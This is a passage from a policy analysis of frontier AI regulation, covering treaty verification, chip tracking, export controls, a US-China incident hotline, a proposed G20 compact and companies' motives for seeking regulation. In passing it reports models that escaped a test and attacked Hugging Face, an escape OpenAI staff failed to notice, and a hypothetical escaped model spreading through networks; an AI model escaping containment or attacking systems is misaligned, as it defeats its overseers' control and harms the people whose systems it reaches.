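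They also disagree about how long the problem will take to solve. Amodei thinks the year or two he wants to gain could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might help substantially, but they want a treaty that can last much longer in case it doesn't. Amodei's estimate is shorter partly because he thinks AI might do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and systems that are good enough may not be trustworthy.

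Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent, is seeking a technical solution. His non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and that could also act as a check on other systems. He treats domestic rules and a ban on superintelligence as compatible, having helped to chair the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice and signed the Superintelligence Statement.

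### How much one developer outside the rules matters

The evidence so far supports the third step. How much this matters depends on how many developers are outside the rules and how far they lag behind regulated developers.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing extinction every year. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 per cent. If a strict rule cuts the risk to 0.2 per cent for four of them, the total falls to 1 − (0.998^4 × 0.98), or 2.8 per cent. About 70 per cent of the remaining risk comes from the one developer outside the rule.

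| Situation | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 9.6% | 64% |
| The rule covers four of the five | 2.8% | 25% |
| The rule covers four, and the fifth is three years behind | 0.8% for three years, then 2.8% | 20% |
| The rule covers all five | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The figures are invented, and real risks would change as models improved, but they show why people who agree on the facts can disagree about domestic rules. In this example, a rule that covers four developers would be one of the most valuable laws ever passed because it removes about 70 per cent of the yearly risk, but it would still leave a 1-in-4 chance of extinction within a decade.

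The rule helps more if the fifth developer is years behind. In the first three years, while that developer's models are still too weak to be dangerous, the rule reduces the combined risk from about 22 per cent to 2.4 per cent. That time is useful only if somebody spends it on work such as developing reliable tests or negotiating a treaty that covers the fifth developer.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Under a deal that bound only the United States and China, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. The gap can also shrink suddenly if someone steals a leading model or its developer publishes the weights. Security rules for American companies therefore have effects beyond the United States, because they help keep developers outside the rules behind.

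### Whether strict rules could make things worse

Amodei describes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. By that reasoning, slowing the four developers in the illustration might make the fifth more dangerous, because it could take the lead, attract investment and face weaker defences. But the fifth developer's yearly risk would have to more than quadruple, from 2 per cent to about 8.9 per cent, to cancel the whole benefit of the rule.

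Rules that slow the leading companies could make extinction more likely if those companies' AI was what kept everyone else's under control. This is less plausible if a lead mainly lets them build the next model sooner. This objection to regulation also depends on which harm someone fears, because a Chinese lead could be a disaster for democracy without making extinction any more likely. Both harms are serious, but a rule that prevents one can worsen the other.

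The objection has less force against a worldwide halt, which would bind China too. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. As Fudan University summarises the idea, leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, under the same conditions and with effective verification. Disagreement over such a halt is largely about whether anyone could check that every laboratory had stopped.

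Concentration of power is a separate worry. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting who can build AI puts it in fewer hands and creates single points of failure. The draft treaty would give governments new powers to track chips and researchers, and would leave the main decisions to an executive council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Other countries would have good reason to dislike this arrangement.

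Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the current course is more dangerous because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give between one and ten people unrivalled economic and military power. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence is coming soon, but it will not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who think such a sudden leap is unlikely and that the treaty would sacrifice real freedom to prevent it.

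### Whether only a halt would do

The fourth step follows only if preventing extinction means bringing the risk close to zero. If it means reducing the risk as far as possible, domestic rules can help a great deal, and rules covering every developer could help more. In the illustration, extending the strict rule to the fifth developer cuts the yearly risk from 2.8 to 1.0 per cent without halting development.

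Even a risk of 1.0 per cent a year would be far above what governments accept from nuclear power. A halt that everyone obeyed would remove that risk. But if the four developers stopped and the fifth carried on in secret, the fifth's yearly risk of 2 per cent would remain, which is not much better than the 2.8 per cent under a domestic rule that let the four continue. Most of a halt's advantage comes from catching the fifth developer. A strict treaty with poor verification would achieve less than its supporters hope, and those who complied would give up a great deal.

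The choice between a halt and common worldwide standards therefore depends on whether inspectors can tell which models are safe. The illustration's figure of 0.2 per cent applies only if they can. If they can't, a company could meet every standard and still run a 2 per cent risk, and a halt would be the only rule that worked. The AI Security Institute's letter suggests that this is close to the truth for systems much more capable than today's.

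Someone who accepts this can still support starting with domestic rules. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan in which countries coordinate before the United States passes serious regulation. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that in reality the opposite order may be good. Domestic rules would give evaluators experience and show which checks work. They would also make it easier for Washington to ask for inspections in China, since American companies would already accept inspections themselves.

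### Whether inspectors could find the chips

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by the Institute for Progress' count, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI. In their letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI deliberately.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well existing ideas would work. It compares eight proposals for international agreements and divides enforcement into three tasks: checking what monitored chips are doing, keeping new chips inside the monitoring system, and finding hidden chips.

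They think governments could carry out the checks on monitored chips. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results matched. If inspectors were still unsure, they could cut power to the whole building.

New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. As a last resort, governments could stop production altogether.

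Hidden chips are the weak point. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further work.

| Size of site, in H100-equivalents | What someone could see from outside |
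|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, about the power used by 10,000 H100s. In one test, a program for spotting data centres identified every site above that size and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. As calculated above, even a site with 10,000 could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in three days.

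Dangerous AI projects get harder to detect as the computing power they need falls. If that requirement falls by a factor of three each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four, and satellites might then be useless for finding it. This is the best argument for starting soon. It is also the best argument for the draft treaty's unpopular ban on research, which would slow the fall in computing requirements.

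*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers verifying a research ban with a check that allows companies to run existing models but not to train large new ones. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, the paper concludes that inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster. Inspectors could also examine training data, for instance to detect AI-written text where the rules limited its use.

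Ordinary inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, meant to catch an owner who actively deceives inspectors, are not yet feasible.

A treaty signed soon would probably make it possible to detect most large projects, though not one that a determined state had hidden well. In case B, where a foreign developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, the draft treaty would work better than any EU or US rule because it would control the chips before training began. But once the weights were public, inspectors would have to look for anyone running the model. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason not to wait, since controls on running models would have to be much more invasive than controls on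 training them.

### European leverage

The EU could require more in return for access to its market, such as an outside audit of every frontier model a company has, including those it never sells in Europe. But this would still affect only companies that want European customers.

The Dutch company ASML gives Europe more leverage than access to the European market does, because a developer can do without European customers but nobody can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines. If the Netherlands and its allies sold those machines only to factories that tracked every AI chip they made, the tracking would cover chips even in countries where the AI Act has no force. The rule would not affect existing chips, and it would need support from the United States and Taiwan.

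### Chip export controls

The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Anthropic argues that these controls protect democracies' substantial lead in computing power, and that democracies must stay ahead. In the illustration, the controls keep the fifth developer further behind but do nothing to make its work safer. A developer that is short of chips and in a hurry might spend less on safety.

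Some technology also gets past the controls. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026) said that recent smuggling cases and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced US AI technology had reached China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills to tighten the rules. One of them, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location.

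Better checks on AI chip exports could later help verify a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours of data centres, directed by an auditor, and surprise requests for a customer to send chips back, which a customer who had passed them on could not do. These methods detect violations but leave punishment to governments. Using them on exports would give inspectors practice before a treaty depended on them.

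Export controls may also make a treaty harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the common American view of AI as a contest that only one country can win. If Beijing believes that the United States wants to keep it permanently behind, it has little reason to let inspectors into its data centres. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. But the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs warns that the controls weaken if they might be traded away, because allies become less willing to cooperate and companies keep their Chinese business in the hope of easier rules. Limiting the offer to chips in monitored facilities would reduce that problem, since both governments could see how the chips were used.

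### The US–China incident hotline

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that China's State Council confirmed both the next day. A few weeks after the announcement, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay.

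The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China should be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their AI models. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

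A hotline could help after an escape. If a Chinese model were spreading through American networks, engineers in both countries would need to know what it was and how to recognise its copies, and each government would need to know that the other had not attacked it. But someone has to notice an incident before anyone can warn of it, and OpenAI's staff failed to notice theirs in July. A government might also hesitate to tell a rival that its best model had escaped.

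The channel does not limit what either country builds. The accompanying dialogue may matter more. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. This would not commit either side to a halt, but it would let them halt sooner if both later wanted to.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

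Burnham's proposal is the broadest of the proposed agreements that have a date. He told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, hours after Trump had told it that he would resist attempts to rein in AI (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Britain had not then signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

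On 30 November Burnham put the same principle at the centre of his own plan. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four points, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
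- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Hassabis endorsed the call the same day. The G20 is a sensible place to try, since the United States, China and the EU all belong to it. The AI Security Institute will publish draft standards for discussion, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that have no testers of their own.

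But the four points resemble existing disclosure and testing rules in Europe and parts of the United States. They don't limit capability or specify who could halt a training run or what would happen to a country that refused to join. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so Trump could block strong wording or ignore it later.

The Manchester summit is in November 2027, which is slow for a danger that Burnham himself describes as a tipping point. However, Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks the schedule could change dramatically. The latest date in Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents is September 2027, two months before the summit.

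Britain could act sooner on its own territory. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law on training and internal use would directly bind one of the three leading developers. The measures Burnham announced on 30 November included a cyber-security bill and more money for testing, but no law on frontier models.

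## Why a company might ask to be regulated

Most companies resist limits on their business, but Anthropic and OpenAI ask for them. The debate often confuses whether a speaker believes the warning with whether the proposed rule would help the speaker's company. Both can be true, just as a maker of smoke alarms may believe that alarms save lives and also profit from a law requiring one in every home.

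Whether the law is good depends on how many lives the alarms save and what they cost, not on either of these facts. In the same way, a rule that an AI company asks for could prevent extinction or achieve nothing, whether the company is cynical or frightened.

### Sincere fear

Company leaders may mean what they say. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before he had a company to protect. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity this decade (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*). Coxon had less reason to protect Anthropic's image after resigning, but could still be wrong about former colleagues.

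In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the commentator Ojha rejects the idea that Amodei writes about danger to protect Anthropic's market position, and praises his willingness to take opposing arguments seriously. That willingness is weak evidence that his motive isn't commercial, because a skilled lobbyist would show it too.

Amodei defends building AI against the objection that people who fear it should stop. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company at the frontier shows that responsible practices are possible and pushes others to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says the companies almost always become more interested in them.

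This may well be true, but the head of a company worth more than a trillion dollars also has a financial interest in believing it, and that interest can influence even a sincere belief.

If a company asks for regulation mainly because it fears the dangers of AI, it should support strict rules even when they cost it more than they cost its rivals. It should also give the same warnings when no law is under discussion, and sometimes hold a product back without being forced to.

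### A race that nobody can leave alone

A company may want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to go first. Suppose companies A and B face the same choice between slowing down and racing. The numbers below are illustrative scores for how good each outcome is for company A.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's score with no rule | A's score with a penalty of 2 for racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 3 | 3 |
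| Race | Slow | 4 | 2 |
| Slow | Race | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Race | 1 | −1 |

Without a rule, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down. Economists call this a collective-action problem. The penalty for racing reverses the choice, because A now does better by slowing down. It gets 3 instead of 2 if B slows down, and 0 instead of −1 if B races.

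A company can therefore race while sincerely asking for a rule against racing, because the rule would also change what its rivals do.

The average penalty has to exceed 1. If inspectors caught only 40 per cent of the companies that raced, the average penalty would be 0.8 and both companies would race again. A company with this motive should therefore want strict inspections, including of itself, and find a purely voluntary agreement inadequate.

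These scores assume that a company does best by racing alone. A leader who truly fears losing control might score that outcome at 2, below the 3 for slowing down together. Each company would then slow down without a penalty if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. Reliable inspections of a rival would then be more useful than fines, which may partly explain why Amodei emphasises evaluators inside every company.

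### Whether companies need permission to slow down

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Speaking about fears of AI, he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang similarly argues that the AI companies are "companies with agency" and can decline to launch a product they think is unsafe (TechSpot, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut*).

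Sacks and Huang are right that no law forces a company to train or release a model. A company that expects its next model to kill everyone should stop, whatever its rivals do. The decision is harder for a company that thinks its model adds little to a danger its rivals will create anyway, because stopping alone would hurt the company badly and protect almost nobody. Amodei's reply, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, is that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

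Competition law is another obstacle to slowing down together, because a group of rivals may need permission that a single company doesn't. In September, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" so that companies could discuss safety standards. TechSpot reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face an antitrust lawsuit over an agreement to slow AI development, which the plaintiffs call self-serving.

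Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller AI developer Cohere, thinks the government should refuse. He called Amodei's plan for joint standards "a cartel by any other name" and accused its supporters of using fear to "dictate the terms for everyone else", according to Ingham.

The scores in the table support part of his argument, because they would also fit a price-fixing cartel in which two shops might each get 3 by keeping prices high and 1 by competing. In a cartel the gain comes from customers, whereas in a safety agreement it should come from a lower risk to everyone. An agreement between AI companies to train new models less often could do both, since it would make them safer and also save them billions of dollars on computing. This is a good reason for a government to set any limit itself, in public, after hearing from companies like Cohere.

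### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means shaping rules or a regulator to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. The classic source is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although he never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler, a University of Chicago economist, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

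Stigler identified four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over who can enter the market, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Control over entry is often better for the industry than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new competitors who take a share of the money. He pointed out that the board that licensed US airlines had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

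Stigler's main test concerned lorries. By the early 1930s every US state limited their size and weight. These limits helped to protect roads, but they could also protect the railways, which faced competition from lorries, especially on short journeys. Stigler found that states tended to allow heavier lorries where the average rail journey was longer and lorries were therefore less of a threat to the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one and so did not compete with the railway.

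According to a critique in ProMarket, Stigler overclaims by treating capture as the general rule. The blog Conversable Economist (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute version of the claim. He points out that regulations can improve safety and still favour large firms. For example, drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and a large company can bear that cost far more easily than a small one.

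A company that wanted to capture regulation would favour licences that established firms could easily get and a standards body they could influence, and it would resist exemptions for newcomers. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal fits the first part of this pattern, though he also said at the time that he opposed regulatory capture (Fortune, 2023).

A licence can keep out competitors, but it is also one of the few tools that can stop a dangerous model before training begins. Someone worried about either competitors or extinction could therefore ask for one. The terms of the licence would be better evidence of the motive than the request itself, particularly who can apply, what it costs and whether existing companies must qualify again.

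### Raising rivals' costs

A company can also profit from a regulator it doesn't influence. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed how a dominant firm can gain from a rule that raises every firm's costs. They noted that a compulsory product standard may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

The strategy is profitable if the rule raises the price a company can charge by more than it raises the company's average cost. Suppose a rule adds 10 cents to a large company's cost of serving each customer and 2 dollars to a small rival's. If the market price rises by 50 cents, the large company earns 40 cents more per customer, even if the rival stays in business. By contrast, a company that cuts prices to drive out a competitor has to lose money first.

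Anthropic says its SB 53 plan mostly built on its existing practices, so a law requiring them would cost it little but might cost a less careful competitor a lot. If the practices reduce risk, a good safety law should have this effect, because its purpose is to make careless companies pay for them. A better reason for suspicion would be requirements that are expensive for rivals but do little for safety.

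### What a size threshold changes

Many compliance costs are fixed. A test for dangerous biological knowledge costs about the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If a rule costs every covered company 20 million dollars a year, it takes a larger share of revenue from a small company than from a large one.

| Company's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if the rule covers everyone | Cost if the rule starts at $500 million |
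|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| $501 million | 4% | 4% |
| $499 million | 4% | Nothing |
| $100 million | 20% | Nothing |

If the rule covers every company, the smallest pays 200 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. A threshold that exempts the smallest company reverses this, because the largest still pays 20 million dollars and the smallest avoids that cost. The threshold does not help a company with revenue of 1 billion dollars, which may be the largest company's most serious challenger. That company still pays 20 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest.

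The threshold also penalizes companies for growing past it. A company whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would gain $2 million in sales but face $20 million in costs. Lawmakers could avoid this by phasing in the duties or by funding the tests with a levy that rises with revenue.

A rule with exemptions can still result from capture. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received only 3.8 per cent. But a wide exemption reduces what a large company can gain from a rule.

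### Sacks's objection and Amodei's reply

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because it would create fixed costs that large developers can absorb and start-ups can't. He argued that such costs would be unworkable for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same charge, saying stricter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

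Sacks's most specific complaint is about the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he said on 30 November was about 100 times below the computing power used for leading models (EconoTimes, 2026, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). In October he wrote that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*).

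He has a point about computing power. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. If each chip rented for, say, 2 dollars an hour, that would cost about 14 million dollars, less than the 20 million in yearly compliance costs assumed above. A rule based on computing power alone could therefore more than double what a start-up had to spend in its first year.

Anthropic's June proposal avoids this because it covers only developers whose AI revenue or research spending exceeds a fixed threshold. If the bill keeps that test, Sacks's objection is weak for start-ups, though it gets stronger as the industry grows and more companies pass the thresholds. Lawmakers could raise the thresholds over time.

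Amodei had answered the general charge in August, in a post on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and gave several examples:

- SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below 500 million dollars. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, had a lower threshold, and Anthropic objected to it.
- The testing process that Anthropic has recommended to the federal government is more rigorous for frontier models than for weaker ones.
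- A limit on the pace of the very best models would let other developers catch up, including those that publish open-weight models.

Amodei slightly overstates the exemption in SB 53, since small developers of frontier models still have a few light duties, but his main point stands.

The last example, a limit that binds only the leaders, is the most important. It hurts them at first, but any challenger that catches up becomes subject to the same limit, so the rule also makes the leaders harder to overtake. Whether this helps or hurts Anthropic depends on whether it expects to stay ahead.

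Amodei also rejects the idea that regulation always concentrates power. He compares fair institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He argues that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because the best models require so much computing power. Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten US firms were building frontier systems, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A rule limited to those firms would do little to stop newcomers, since the cost of chips already keeps most of them out.

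Protecting competition conflicts with preventing extinction. Exempting smaller models from regulation can make a company's proposal look less self-interested, but it can also make the proposal less safe. As VandeHei and Allen note in reply to Sacks, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Laws often pass because people with very different motives support them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle gives the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for them because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to close. The regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to administer.

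The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" comparison to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He describes the Baptists as people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a government-approved cartel protected from start-ups and open-source competition. His investment firm, a16z, which published the essay, backs many AI start-ups and so has its own financial interest in how AI is regulated.

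Andreessen argues that the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks grew much larger after it passed. He writes that the bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right.

The theory explains how a law gets enough support, but it doesn't show that the law is bad. A Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness even though bootleggers like it. Andreessen accepts that people's arguments deserve an answer on the merits, whatever their motives. He argues that AI is mathematics and has no goals, so the idea that it will decide to kill people is a "category error". The July attack on Hugging Face counts against this and against LeCun's similar argument.

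Baptists and bootleggers are most likely to disagree about enforcement. Baptists want less drinking, whereas bootleggers want the bars to close and the police to ignore illegal sales. An AI company with a bootlegger's motive would want a high barrier to entry and few checks afterwards. It would be less keen on outside evaluators in its offices, or on an agency that could stop its next training run.

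### Open models and Nvidia's interests

Stigler wrote that butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage the production of bread. A company that sells access to a closed model has a similar reason to dislike a free open-weight model that customers can run themselves instead.

In July 2026, 25 companies and groups published a letter asking Washington not to crack down on open-weight AI. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to Constantin (2026), *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. A report said OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls, according to the headline of Hsiao (2026), *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*. Amodei says the right rules can leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks.

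Those absences are consistent with a commercial motive, but equally consistent with a safety motive, because nobody can take back model weights once they are published. A better test is whether a company wants to restrict only open models near the frontier or also weaker ones that merely undercut its prices.

Nvidia also has a financial interest in how AI is regulated. It sells the chips used to build and run AI models, so it gains when more people do either, and a slowdown could reduce its sales. It now also owns Hugging Face, which distributes open models. These interests don't make Huang wrong, but his opposition to regulation deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's support for it.

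Huang told journalists in Scotland in September that lawmakers should regulate products, not the underlying technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). Medicine and transport already have their own rules, he said, and governments can add new laws where a use of AI goes wrong. He wants companies to test products strictly in sealed laboratories before release, as carmakers do. Earlier that week he had said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed.

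Huang's approach suits a faulty medical chatbot, but it wouldn't cover a model that becomes dangerous before anyone sells it. A sealed laboratory helps only if models can't escape, and the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test. Huang himself said that if companies had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He therefore disagrees with the company leaders mainly about whether containment is ordinary engineering. If he is wrong about that, his remedy of shutting the labs is harsher than Amodei's.

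### Milder rules, lawsuits and publicity

A company may ask for a mild rule to avoid a strict one. Suppose it sees a 40 per cent chance of a law that would cost it 1 billion dollars, an expected cost of 400 million. It would gain by supporting a federal law that would cost it 100 million and rule out the strict one. If the chance of the strict law fell to 5 per cent, its expected cost would be 50 million, and the company would do better to oppose both.

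A company with this motive should support regulation more as the threat grows and less as it recedes. It would also want federal law to stop states from setting stricter rules. Amodei wrote in August that six months earlier most of the industry had been pushing to override all state regulation, with no apparent federal approach to replace it. That outcome would have suited those companies even better than a mild rule.

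Regulation might also protect a company from lawsuits. Huang described AI companies' potential civil and criminal liability as "incredible". Once the Food and Drug Administration has approved a high-risk medical device, patients usually cannot sue the manufacturer under state law over the approved design. An AI company that wanted similar protection would ask for a rule that makes passing a test a defence in court. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published plans both leave developers open to lawsuits, so this motive does not explain those plans well.

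Finally, a warning can work as an advertisement. If a company says its product might overpower humanity, customers and investors may conclude that it is capable enough for ordinary work such as writing software. Andreessen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's regret over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

Advertising doesn't explain why a company would propose that an agency should be able to block its products, though it could explain dramatic statements about future models. A company that only wanted publicity could issue the warning without proposing regulation. It would also prefer to describe its models as powerful than to admit that its staff had lost track of what the models were doing. Amodei's latest essay may have little advertising value anyway. EconoTimes reported that the investment firm Wedbush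 expected the essay to have little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

A company may have several motives for asking to be regulated, and no single observation can show what they are. But some behaviour is much more likely under one explanation than another.

- The company gives up revenue or delays a model when no law requires it and rivals continue. This is strong evidence of sincere fear. Failing to do so is only weak evidence against it, because a frightened company may also feel unable to slow down alone.
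- It supports strict inspections and penalties for itself. That is what a company trapped in a race should want, and a company seeking an easy life should not.
- It argues for exempting small developers, even those that compete with it. Capture and raising rivals' costs both predict the opposite, unless its serious competitors are all large.
- Its support for a mild law disappears when a strict one becomes unlikely. This suggests that it mainly wanted to avoid the strict law.
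- It asks for immunity from lawsuits or for a federal ceiling on state rules, and offers little safety in exchange.
- It supports a bill in public while its lobbyists or political donations work against similar bills.

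## What the companies have done when rules were at stake

OpenAI was lobbying on AI law before Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act, and TIME published the paper the following June. Earlier drafts of the Act suggested treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The version that the European Parliament approved in 2023 left out the wording on general-purpose systems. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so OpenAI's paper may not have caused the change.

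Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the remark within days.

All of this is consistent with a fear of extinction. The high-risk rules mainly cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and someone could think them a poor fit for GPT-3 while still wanting far more capable models to require a licence. The companies' responses to bills aimed at the most dangerous models are better evidence of their motives.

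### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered new models only if they cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would have been exempt.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. OpenAI wrote that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Meta worried about the bill's effect on open-weight models. Elon Musk called the decision a "tough call" but supported the bill, even though it would have covered his company xAI.

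Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill. One removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened, though the state could still have asked a court to stop a dangerous activity. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain.

That change made the bill worse at preventing extinction, because penalties after the event can't be enforced if nobody survives. Amodei has since changed his position and now wants an agency that can block a training run. He says the risks were less clear in earlier years, which is plausible, but Anthropic still helped to weaken the strictest state bill that came close to becoming law.

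### Positions on later bills

| Proposal | Supporters among the companies | Companies and groups that opposed it or sought changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, through lobbyists | Anthropic |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI, which wanted other compliance to count instead, and industry trade groups |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic, once the governor had signed it | A political committee funded by a16z and OpenAI's president |
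| Illinois's SB 3444, a limit on liability (2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic |

The proposed ban on state AI laws would have freed every developer from rules like SB 53 without replacing them with a federal law. In June 2025 Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. OpenAI had asked the White House that March to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

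OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies as compliant with SB 53 if they had signed the EU's Code or a testing agreement with the federal government. This would have avoided duplication, but it would also have let companies satisfy a state law by signing a voluntary federal agreement.

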